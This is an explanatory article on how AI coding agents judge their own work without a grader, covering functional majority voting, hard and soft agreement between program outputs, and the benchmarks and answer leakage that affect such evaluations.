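# Self-validation and self-consistency: how AI agents assess their own work without a human grader

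## What it means to assess an agent's work without a grader

Self-validation and self-consistency are two ways for an AI agent to judge its own work without a person or answer key. An agent here is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for instance to edit files and run code, before it hands in a result. Self-validation covers any check the agent makes of its own work, such as running it, writing tests for it or reviewing it. Self-consistency means sampling several results and treating agreement among them as a sign that they are right. Much of the research concerns programming, because a computer can run a program and compare what it does with what it should do.

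For example, suppose an agent is given a bug report for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and nobody will review its fix. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that x to the power n and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` missed the root 0. The agent can add a check for the case where p divides a, then rerun the user's example and check that the result includes 0. It can write tests with other numbers, though these tests may themselves be wrong. It can run the library's existing tests to find out whether the change broke something else. It can also start over several times and compare what the different fixes do.

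All of this depends on the agent's own reading of the report. The developers who fixed the real bug closed two other reports with the same change, and their tests cover all three. The bug later became a task in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems), but the task description leaves out the other two reports. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models often fix the described bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. Running more code would not have helped them. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) treats a task description as a "lossy compression" of what its author wanted. An agent can probe its environment, for example to learn how a library behaves, but it can learn what the author wanted only from the description.

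An agent without a grader may face two decisions. If it has made several complete attempts at the task, called candidates, it has to pick one to hand in. It may also have to decide whether to trust a single result, keep working, or report that it is unsure. A bad pick throws away a correct candidate. Misplaced trust leads to a silent miss, which is wrong work that the agent hands in as finished without warning. A method can be good at picking candidates but useless for deciding whether to trust one, because when it ranks eight wrong programs, one of them still comes first.

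### Where the methods came from

Self-consistency began with questions that have short answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave models arithmetic and commonsense questions and had them write out their reasoning. They sampled 40 versions and took the most frequent final answer, instead of keeping only the model's most likely reasoning. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. The method needs no human labels or extra training, but the answers must come from a fixed set so that two of them can match. This is a problem for code, because two programs that do the same job rarely match as text.

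AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, compared programs by their behaviour. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that the system sampled up to millions of programs per problem and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It ran the rest on newly generated inputs and grouped the programs that produced the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten.

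In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had the model that wrote the programs also write tests, each with an input and an expected output. They chose a program based on both the tests it passed and its agreement with other programs. They explicitly assumed that wrong programs are diverse and seldom agree by chance. AlphaCode and the original voting method make much the same assumption. It fails when a model keeps making the same mistake, because the votes then go to the wrong answer.

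In self-debugging, from 2023, the model runs its program, reads the error or the failing test, and repairs the code, rather than choosing among finished programs. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) made this a separate task called self-repair in *LiveCodeBench*. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a recent version, the agent writes tests before code. After a failure it may revise either one, and after a success it may stop or write more demanding tests.

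### Measuring a choice among candidates

To measure how well an agent assesses its own work, researchers check its candidates against hidden tests, which the agent never sees and which serve only to decide whether its work is correct. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved by a single attempt, or by the one candidate finally chosen. Pass@k is the share of tasks for which at least one of k candidates is correct. Oracle selection means choosing with knowledge of the hidden tests. It finds a correct candidate whenever there is one, so its score equals pass@k, which is the highest score possible when choosing from the same candidates.

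Take an invented example: 100 tasks with eight candidates each.

| Correct candidates | Tasks | Solved by a random pick | Solved by the method's pick | Solved by oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Four of eight | 40 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| None | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

A random pick solves 50% of the tasks, pass@8 is 70%, and the method's own pick solves 60%. The distance from 60 to 70 is the verification gap: ten tasks where the agent had a correct candidate and handed in a wrong one. The recovered share compares what the method gained over a random pick with what it could have gained:

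recovered share = (60 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 1/2

How a candidate is chosen affects the result only on the 40 mixed tasks. When all eight candidates are right, or all eight are wrong, every method does equally well.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the verification gap the "generation-verification gap", and *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "oracle-gap recovery" for the same idea as the recovered share. The second paper also explains how pass@k grows with k. If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability q, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, and pass@k is the average of this over all tasks. When q is 10%, at least one of eight attempts is correct 57% of the time. If a task's q is zero, more attempts don't help, so pass@k levels off at the share of tasks the model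 can solve at all.

The possible gain from choosing among candidates can be large. Chen and colleagues cited an early OpenAI code model with a pass@1 of 33.5% and a pass@100 of 77.4% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The gain can also be small, and then recovering a high share of it means little. In *How Much Evidence Should a Coding Agent's Self-Correction Carry?* (2026), a selector with access to four public test runs chose among eight candidate programs and reached 71.4% on one benchmark. Oracle selection reached 75.4%, so a perfect method could have added only four points.

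A wide gap does not by itself show what went wrong. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates the causes of one such gap, using up to 500 candidates per task from a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On BigCodeBench, another set of Python tasks, CodeT's rule picked a correct program for 54.7% of the tasks. The best possible use of the same self-written tests would have reached 61.7%, and about 80% of the tasks had at least one correct candidate. The rule therefore accounted for seven points of the gap, and the tests for nearly nineteen, because correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on them.

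Deciding whether to trust a single result requires a different measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a confidence signal ranks a randomly chosen correct result above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### The benchmarks and their hidden tests

Researchers therefore still use a grader to score methods that work without one. They withhold the correct answers from the agent and use them to score its work after it has finished. Most of the results in later sections come from six benchmarks.

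The May 2024 version of **LiveCodeBench** has 511 programming contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Jain and colleagues recorded when each problem appeared, so researchers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. The model sees the problem statement and a few example tests, and its program has to pass all the unseen tests.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark, with 584 problems from Codeforces and two major international contests, the ICPC and the IOI, along with the contests' full test sets. When it was published in mid-2025, the best model working without tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, but that result is now out of date.

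**SWE-bench Verified** uses real software rather than contest puzzles. Its 500 tasks, including the SymPy bug, come from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a bug report or feature request and the code as it stood before the fix. Its change must pass tests that failed before the true fix, as well as tests that passed both before and after it.

**SWE-Bench Pro** (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) follows the same plan with larger code changes. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories, and the true fix averages 107 lines across four files. Of these tasks, 731 are public and the rest are private, including 276 from the proprietary code of startups.

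**SWT-bench** (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reverses the task by having the agent write a test that reproduces the reported bug. The agent succeeds if at least one of its tests fails on the original code and passes after the true fix, and none of its tests fails after the fix. Across the benchmark's 1,983 tasks, the projects' existing tests run 70% of the lines that the fix will change, but almost none of those tests fails because of the bug, so agents need to write their own.

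**Terminal-Bench** covers work at a command line, such as configuring systems, training models and debugging. Each task comes with a written instruction, an isolated environment, a test suite and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), which used the 89 tasks of version 2.0. A score means little without its version number. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, and version 4.0 has since dropped eight tasks and repaired nineteen.

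Hidden tests can also be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. By then, leading models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

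Some of the broken tasks have tests so strict that they reject correct work, for instance because they require a function name that the description never mentions. Other tests are too weak and accept incomplete work. The AlphaCode team inspected accepted programs by hand and judged 30% of them wrong on HumanEval and 60% on APPS, another early benchmark. Weak tests especially distort pass@k, because oracle selection needs only one candidate to pass and each extra candidate adds another chance for a wrong program to do so. Part of a measured verification gap may therefore come from wrong programs that passed weak tests.

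### How right answers leak in

A method works without a grader only if nothing in it depends on the right answers. In published work, methods can depend on them in several ways, and the researchers are often fully aware of this.

Public example tests are the most common. A contest problem usually comes with a few inputs and their correct outputs. Methods that discard every program failing these tests, as AlphaCode did, rely on answers from the people who set the problem. This is fair in a contest, but the results are weaker evidence about an agent whose instructions contain no worked examples. Chen and colleagues removed the examples from the prompts in their CodeT experiments for this reason, and *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) lists selection by public tests and by generated tests as separate methods.

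Test inputs can leak information from a grader even without the correct outputs. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) compare programs by what they do on LiveCodeBench's own test inputs. They never give the method the correct outputs, and they say they used these inputs to study the vote separately from input quality. But somebody chose those inputs to expose wrong programs. An agent on its own would have to think of the awkward cases itself, and a misunderstanding that made its program wrong could easily make it choose poor inputs too.

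Some methods score candidates with a model called a verifier. If researchers train the verifier on candidates that were labeled right or wrong using hidden tests, the method relies on grading done in advance. AlphaCode relies on hidden tests less directly. The model that generated its extra test inputs was trained partly on the hidden test inputs of older problems. The problems used for scoring were all newer, so their answers stayed secret, but the method did need many problems that already had hidden tests. An agent in a new line of work may have no such problems to train on.

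The agent may also be able to find the answer. A code repository's change history can contain the true fix, so *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) altered the standard SWE-bench Pro environment before testing its model. The fix may also be in the training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the true fix, or exact details of the task description, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Access to the answer mainly improves the candidates, which raises pass@1 and pass@k. It could also make voting look more effective than it is, since candidates that recall the same fix will agree with one another.

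The least visible way for hidden tests to influence an agent's work is through its harness, the program around the model that supplies its instructions and tools and controls when the model checks its work. Developers who try many versions of a harness and keep the one with the best benchmark score have used the hidden tests to design the method, even if the agent never sees a test. In *AgentSWE* (2026), AI systems improved an agent against a visible set of cases. Across 25 runs, the average gain was 13.1 points on those cases and 1.8 points on cases held back. Nine of the runs improved on the visible cases and got worse on the others. Developers usually guard against this by splitting the benchmark before any tuning starts. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 for development and 53 for the final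 test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each.

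## Voting on what programs do

A majority vote is easy to take when the answer is a number, because 18 is the same answer whatever reasoning led to it. Correct programs for the same task rarely have identical text. One may call a built-in sorting function where another uses a loop, and even a different variable name makes two texts differ. If a model wrote 40 correct programs for one task, a vote on their text could easily give each program a single vote.

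Looser comparisons of the text help only a little. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten programs per problem from each of seven small open models. Averaged over the models, a random pick solved 56.5% of 438 LiveCodeBench problems. Choosing from a group of programs with similar text solved 57.4%. Grouping them by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model makes similar for related texts, solved 58.7%. Grouping programs by their behaviour solved 64.7%, against 70.4% for oracle selection. About half of the gain over a random pick came from first discarding programs that failed the public example tests, and grouping by behaviour without that step solved roughly 60.7%.

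In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) cleaned up the text more strictly by renaming all variables and removing the descriptive comments, then compared only the structure of the code. They tested this on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests. In the three model settings they tried, voting on structure never did better than taking the first program with valid syntax.

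### From outputs to votes

To vote on behaviour, an agent samples N programs for the same task and obtains K inputs, whose correct outputs it doesn't need to know. It runs every program on every input and records each program's outputs in a list, called its execution vector. Programs with different text can have the same vector, so the agent compares vectors rather than text to find programs that behave the same way on these inputs.

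Software engineers have long used a similar method called differential testing. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if several programs should do the same job and two give different outputs, at least one has a bug. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two programs can have the same bug.

Comparing outputs also requires that correct programs produce the same output. A program that uses random numbers may produce a different result each time it runs. Some tasks have several right answers, such as finding a shortest route through a maze, so two correct programs can give different outputs.

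Launer and colleagues call their version Functional Majority Voting. It discards every program that crashes, runs out of time or produces badly formed output on any input. Each remaining program c_i then gets a score:

S(c_i) = Σ_{j≠i} Σ_{k=1..K} [o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}]

Here o_{i,k} is the output of program i on input k, and the bracket is 1 if two outputs match and 0 if they don't. A program's score is the number of times its outputs match those of the other programs, across all inputs. The method selects the program with the highest score. Launer and colleagues studied this score on its own, but it predates their work. Shi and colleagues used it to choose programs in 2022, and it was one component of a 2024 system called FunCoder.

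### Hard and soft agreement

This score gives two programs credit for every output they share, which is called soft agreement. The alternative, hard agreement, counts two programs as alike only if all their outputs match. AlphaCode used hard agreement and chose from the largest group of matching programs.

The two rules can choose different programs. Take an invented task with four inputs, for which the right outputs are 3, 7, 0 and 5, and suppose the agent has five programs:

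| Program | Outputs | Size of its identical group | Matches with the other programs | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 7, 0, 5 | 1 | 3 with B, 3 with C | 6 |
| B | 3, 7, 0, 6 | 1 | 3 with A, 2 with C | 5 |
| C | 3, 7, 1, 5 | 1 | 3 with A, 2 with B | 5 |
| D | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 with E | 4 |
| E | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 with D | 4 |

Hard agreement picks D or E, since they are the only two programs that agree on every input, but both are always wrong. Soft agreement picks A, which is correct. B and C each have one bug, but in different places, so at least two of A, B and C give the right output on every input. The almost-correct programs therefore add support to the correct one. Soft agreement fails if the wrong group grows. With one more program that outputs 2, 2, 2, 2, D, E and the new program would score 8 each and beat A.

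Soft agreement can also pick a faulty program where hard agreement picks a correct one. Suppose two programs give the correct outputs (3, 7, 0, 5), and three faulty programs give (3, 7, 0, 6), (3, 7, 1, 6) and (3, 8, 0, 6). Hard agreement picks the correct pair because they are the only programs with identical outputs. Under soft agreement, each correct program scores 11, but the program with outputs (3, 7, 0, 6) scores 12 and wins. All three faulty programs make the same mistake on the last input, and this one matches every other program on three of the four inputs. This could plausibly happen when most candidates mishandle the same unusual case.

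### The signal-to-noise result

Menet and colleagues prove that soft agreement measures the similarity of two programs with less noise. Two programs give the same output on a randomly drawn input with probability μ. The agent doesn't know μ, so it runs both programs on m inputs and estimates their similarity. The signal-to-noise ratio of an estimate is the square of its mean divided by its variance.

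The soft estimate is the fraction of the m outputs that match. A single comparison has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ), and averaging m independent comparisons divides the variance by m. This gives:

soft ratio = μ² / (μ(1 − μ)/m) = mμ / (1 − μ)

The hard estimate is 1 if all m outputs match and 0 otherwise. All of them match with probability μ^m, so the estimate has mean μ^m and variance μ^m(1 − μ^m):

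hard ratio = (μ^m)² / (μ^m(1 − μ^m)) = μ^m / (1 − μ^m)

With μ = 0.8 and m = 5, the soft ratio is 5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 20. Since 0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33, the hard ratio is 0.33 / 0.67, or about 0.49. The soft estimate is about 41 times better on this measure. The theorem guarantees an advantage of at least m², which is 25 here, and it also covers tests that each contain several cases. Under hard agreement, these two programs would count as alike in about a third of such trials and different in the rest. The choice of the five inputs can therefore change the sizes of the groups, and with them the winner.

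The theorem is about measuring similarity, though, and a steadier measurement doesn't always lead to a better choice. If m rises to 20 in the same example, the hard ratio falls to about 0.012 because the hard estimate is now zero about 99% of the time. But zero is the correct result when testing whether the two programs are equivalent. *CoSPlay* (2026) uses the same shrinking probability to argue for hard grouping. As the number of inputs grows, a program becomes exponentially less likely to match a given wrong pattern by accident, while correct programs continue to match one another. This argument covers only accidental matches. Programs built on the same misunderstanding can match on every input, which is the subject of the next section.

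So far, experiments have found little difference between the two rules when programs are chosen purely by agreement. Menet and colleagues compared programs by which self-written tests each one passed, rather than by their full outputs. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on a set of quantum programming tasks, hard agreement solved 47.7% and soft agreement 47.1%. Soft scoring helped more in methods that also counted the tests a program passed. In those methods, hard scores ranked the programs slightly more accurately, but they were noisier and usually led to worse final choices. Jiang and colleagues compared full outputs under a hard and a soft rule in 18 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark, and found no significant difference in any of them. But their benchmarks were easy, and the choice of program could change the result on less than 3% of the problems on average. Nobody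 has yet shown on hard problems that the theoretical advantage of soft agreement leads to many more correct picks.

### Results on LiveCodeBench

Launer and colleagues tested Functional Majority Voting on version 6 of LiveCodeBench with several models from the open Qwen3 family. They sampled 64 programs per problem and ran them on the benchmark's own test inputs. For the 4-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without a long stretch of reasoning first, a single sample solved 30.8% of the problems on average. The vote solved 41.2%, and at least one of the 64 programs was correct for 48.9%. The recovered share was therefore:

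(41.2 − 30.8) / (48.9 − 30.8) = 10.4 / 18.1 = 57%

Much of the gain didn't require all 64 samples, since 32 were enough to pass 40%. Some of it may also have come from removing programs that crash or time out, which the method does before counting votes. A random pick from the remaining programs would already beat a random pick from all 64. Launer and colleagues did not report that comparison, so the vote's own contribution is unclear.

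They did compare Functional Majority Voting with two other methods, using the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model, which reasons at length before it answers. The weaker of the two came from *Semantic Voting* (2025), which is unrelated to the work by Jiang, Yi and Zhu despite its name. It was designed for open-ended text. It converts each response into an embedding and picks the response that is on average most similar to the rest, without running the code. With the Thinking model it solved 48.1%, a surprisingly large gain over the 37.7% solved by a single sample, but it gained very little with the Instruct model. Functional Majority Voting beat it with every model tested.

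The stronger alternative was GenCluster, developed for programming olympiads in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025). It groups programs by hard agreement, then has a language model compare programs from different groups. GenCluster reached 52.7%, and Functional Majority Voting did about as well or better without extra model calls. On these problems, having a model judge the code brought no visible improvement over counting matching outputs.

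### Where the inputs come from

Outside a benchmark, an agent has to produce its own inputs. An input is useful only if it makes a correct and an incorrect program behave differently. Cho and colleagues give an example from a problem that asks for the largest product obtainable from a non-empty group of numbers in a list. All ten sampled programs passed the public examples, but on the list [0, 0, −1] one program correctly returned 0 and another returned 1. Without an input like this one, the two programs might have counted as equivalent in the vote.

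SemanticVote, a method by Jiang and colleagues, begins with 50 programs. A model writes ten short descriptions of kinds of input, such as "an empty list" or "a sorted list with duplicates", and produces five concrete inputs for each. SemanticVote runs every program on all 50 inputs and groups the programs that give the same results on every input. It returns the shortest program from the largest group that ran without errors.

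To find out how much the inputs matter, they kept a fixed pool of 100 programs per problem and changed only the source of the inputs. These were the percentages of HumanEval+ problems that SemanticVote solved:

| Source of inputs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions first, then values | 99.3 | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| Values written directly by the model | 97.8 | 95.8 | 94.5 |
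| Random values of the right type | 94.2 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| Only the examples in the task | 95.0 | 86.6 | 90.9 |

With Gemini 3 Flash, the best inputs raised the result by more than ten points over the worst, while switching between voting rules changed it by less than two. The quality of the inputs mattered more than their number. In a separate test with the same model, five inputs gave 95.1%, ten gave 96.3%, and 30 or more gave 97.0%.

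Some self-made inputs are invalid under the task's rules, and a correct program may crash on them. Jiang and colleagues tested a strict form of majority voting that drops every program with even one crash, and it solved only 44% to 77% of HumanEval+. Often every candidate crashed on at least one input, which left none to vote on. SemanticVote avoids this by recording the type of error as an output, and *CoSPlay* counts a crash as neither for nor against a match. Functional Majority Voting also drops any program that crashes. This did little harm with LiveCodeBench's valid inputs, but it could discard good programs if an agent invented the inputs itself.

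The strict rule also explains why the paper's best behavioural methods beat majority voting by 19 to 52 points. Majority voting in this strict form did worse than taking the first program with valid syntax. Compared with that first program, SemanticVote ranged from 1.2 points worse to 1.8 points better on HumanEval+. On MBPP+, a similar set of basic Python tasks, it was ahead in two of nine settings, level in two and behind in five. The models already solved more than 90% of these problems in one attempt, so there was little left to gain. The experiment is good evidence that inputs matter more than the voting rule, but problems this easy are a poor test of how much voting helps on difficult work.

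DiffCodeGen, a system by He and colleagues, produces inputs without a language model for most tasks. It samples 18 programs and picks one for fuzzing, an automatic process that makes many small changes to inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the program. It then runs all 18 programs on the kept inputs and measures the distance between two programs as the fraction of inputs on which their outputs differ. To remove outliers, it sorts the programs into two clusters by distance and discards the smaller one. It then uses a form of soft agreement, returning the most central program of the larger cluster.

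On version 5 of LiveCodeBench, DiffCodeGen raised GPT-5 nano from 82.5% to 87.1% and GPT-4.1 mini from 59.8% to 65.5%. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano gained only 1.5 points. DiffCodeGen uses no public examples or benchmark inputs, so its results are closer to what an agent could achieve without a grader than those of Launer and colleagues, and the gains are smaller. One likely weakness is that the inputs depend on the program chosen for fuzzing. For example, if that program has no special branch for negative numbers, the fuzzer may not keep any negative inputs.

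Cho and colleagues search for the revealing input directly. Their method takes two programs and treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra. A solver then looks for a permitted value on which the programs behave differently, which is how the method found the list [0, 0, −1]. If the solver finds such a value, the method puts the programs in separate groups, and if it finds none within 15 seconds, the method counts them as equivalent.

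Better separation doesn't always change the winner. When Cho and colleagues gave the solver the limits on valid inputs from the problem statement, its accuracy at judging whether two programs were equivalent rose from 72% to 87%, but the share of problems solved rose only from 64.6% to 64.7%. The public examples mattered far more. Without them, most of the largest group was wrong in 151 cases, up from 78. No choice of inputs can fix such a case if the programs in the group really behave alike.

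### When correct programs are rare

Voting works only if correct programs are common enough to win, and on very hard problems they aren't. Samadi and colleagues encountered this problem at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary school students with six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has several subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

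GenCluster used GPT-OSS-120B to generate 5,000 candidate programs for each subtask. The model also wrote 100 programs that generate random inputs and 100 validators that check whether an input obeys the rules of the task. GenCluster kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, until it had 100 inputs. It then ran every candidate on these inputs and grouped the candidates that produced identical outputs.

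GenCluster then held a tournament among the groups, each represented by the program with the longest written reasoning. The model compared each representative with about ten others, reading two programs at a time and choosing the one it considered better. GenCluster submitted programs from the groups with the most wins, taking one from each group in turn and moving to the next subtask once it had full marks on the current one.

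GenCluster scored 446.75 out of 600, enough for a gold medal, as the best silver medallist had 436.72. Samadi and colleagues also tried other ways to choose submissions from the same 5,000 programs:

| How the submissions were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 300.10 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Groups whose outputs were most common overall | 314.22 |
| Tournament with random representatives | 406.49 |
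| Tournament with longest-reasoning representatives | 446.75 |

Choosing the largest groups was no better than choosing at random. Counting common outputs, which gives credit for partial matches as soft agreement does, added only 14 points. If 50 of 5,000 programs are correct and 500 share the same plausible but wrong approach, a vote will pick the wrong approach. Grouping still helped because the model didn't have to compare thousands of programs that behave alike, but finding the good groups depended on the model's judgment. Adding test inputs made the groups purer but also more numerous, so the good ones were harder to find.

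This result seems to conflict with the LiveCodeBench comparison, where counting matches did as well as the tournament. The most likely explanation is that the LiveCodeBench problems were easier. The Qwen3 models solved about a third of them in a single attempt, so correct programs were common on many problems. The olympiad score also depended on feedback from a grader, which the LiveCodeBench results did not. GenCluster had 50 tries per problem and received the result of each submission, so a good program only had to rank near the top, not first. The best program was in one of the top 50 groups for 35 of the 39 subtasks. An agent that submits a single program would have scored lower.

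In October 2025 this was the first IOI gold medal result with an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Such results have since become less unusual. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 439.28 points on the same contest, also at gold level, for an open model with 30 billion parameters. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a live run at IOI 2026 that used the same basic approach under the contestants' time and submission limits. The run used 50 model-written input generators and validators per problem and a final pool of 1,000 candidates.

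### What voting costs

An agent that votes must generate N programs instead of one, then run each on K inputs. Short programs take little time to run. With 50 programs and 50 inputs, SemanticVote makes 2,500 runs per problem, which took 10 to 30 seconds on a local computer, while generating the programs took 90 to 700 seconds of model time. Cho and colleagues' solver needed about six seconds per LiveCodeBench problem for ten programs and about twice that for twenty.

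The savings in time and tokens are largest compared with methods that use a model to choose among candidates. In tests by He et al. with GPT-4o mini, DiffCodeGen took 22 minutes, while a method in which the model writes inputs to tell candidates apart took 9.9 hours. With a small Qwen model, DiffCodeGen used 1.1 million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and the other method used 27.2 million.

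Running programs can take longer than generating them. Menet and colleagues ran every program against every self-written test suite on 143 quantum programming tasks, with ten programs and ten suites per task, and repeated the experiment five times. The runs took 21.5 hours on a 64-core processor, compared with 12.7 hours for generating all the programs and tests. Doubling both the number of programs and the number of test suites quadruples the number of runs.

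GenCluster is one of the more compute-intensive methods. It used about 7.3 billion tokens to generate candidates for the six olympiad problems and another 7.3 billion to rank the candidates in a tournament.

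## When agreement shows that an answer is right

More samples make a vote more stable, but not always more accurate. As an agent samples the same question more times, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model produces it. A large vote therefore almost always returns the model's most common answer, or modal answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. When the modal answer is wrong, a large vote is almost always wrong too, even if the model often finds the correct answer.

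Take three invented problems:

| Problem | Correct answer | Most common wrong answer | One sample is right | A large vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually solved | 60% | under 5% | 60% | 100% |
| Scattered errors | 40% | under 5% | 40% | 100% |
| Popular mistake | 30% | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Average | | | 43% | 67% |

On the second problem, where the errors are scattered, the model is right only 40% of the time, but the vote still succeeds because no single wrong answer is nearly as common. On the third, where one mistake is popular, a single sample has a 30% chance of being right, while a vote over 100 samples has a chance of about 1%. Voting gains 40 points on the first problem and 60 on the second, but loses about 30 on the third. It would lower the overall score on a benchmark with enough problems like the third.

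The winning answer's share of the votes doesn't reliably show whether it is right either. In one case a wrong answer wins with 50% of the votes, while on the problem with scattered errors the right answer wins with only 40%. An agent that trusted any answer with at least half the votes would accept the wrong answer and reject the right one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that one sample is correct, and let m be the number of samples. The vote can fail because the model's modal answer is wrong, or because the m samples happen to give a different majority from the modal answer. The probability of an unrepresentative majority is at most:

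exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

With ρ = 0.6 and 201 samples, this comes to 1.8%, so the vote is right at least 98.2% of the time. With ρ = 0.4, by the same formula, the vote is wrong at least 98.2% of the time. About 60% of the samples agree in both cases, so nobody can tell from the votes alone which case applies. More samples reduce the sampling error but can't correct a wrong modal answer, and finding out whether it is wrong generally takes information from outside the model.

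One response is to give some votes more weight than others. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs several programs on about a thousand random inputs and records which programs give the most common output on each one. It then applies the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method for combining the judgments of unreliable human annotators. The model estimates each program's error rate and whether the majority or the minority is more likely to be right on each input. A reliable minority can therefore outweigh an unreliable majority. But the model assumes that, given which side is right, the programs make their errors independently. Programs written from the same misunderstanding break this assumption, because they agree on every input the misunderstanding affects and can all appear reliable.

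### What disagreement proves

In differential testing, disagreement between programs reveals a bug. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between a model's own programs, or "incoherence", to calculate a minimum error rate.

Suppose a sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input with probability e, and two independently sampled programs disagree with probability d. If the input has only one right output, the two programs can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. The probability of that is at most e + e, so:

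d ≤ 2e, and therefore e ≥ d/2

If two programs disagree on 30% of inputs, the error rate is at least 15%.

The disagreement rate doesn't set a matching upper limit on the error rate. Suppose every program gives either the right output or one particular wrong output. Two programs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, whether the error rate is 10% or 90%. The bound guarantees an error rate of at least 9% in both cases, which is close to the true rate in the first case and far below it in the second. If every program makes the same mistake, they never disagree, and the bound is 0%.

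Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, using ten programs per task and a thousand inputs made by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs. When a model's programs made errors on a task, they disagreed with one another 69% of the time on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. In the remaining third or so of cases, the programs agreed despite the errors. On tasks where all the programs agreed, the average error rate was 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% across all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%.

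Sampling more programs, and more varied ones, exposed more of the errors. With GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs per task detected 40% of the faulty tasks, and comparing fifty detected 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes sampling more random, increased detection from 54% to about 81%. Running a hundred times as many inputs added only about six percentage points.

Ranking the 16 models by how often each one's programs disagreed with each other also gave almost the same order as ranking them by their true errors, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Researchers could therefore compare models without writing reference solutions, though a model that always repeats its mistakes would rank higher than it should.

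### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Agreement could still be useful if the answers a model agrees on were usually correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They sampled each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

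Higher agreement was only weakly associated with more correct votes. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 depending on the model, benchmark and prompt, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples for 77% of the GPQA results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its samples agreed less often. When it reasoned step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

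The participants wrote their own prompts, which could have affected the comparison. Ding therefore repeated it with a fixed prompt on 48 GPQA questions. For both models, the majority answer was right on 48% of the questions, but GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more. The models date from April 2025, so the error rates themselves are out of date.

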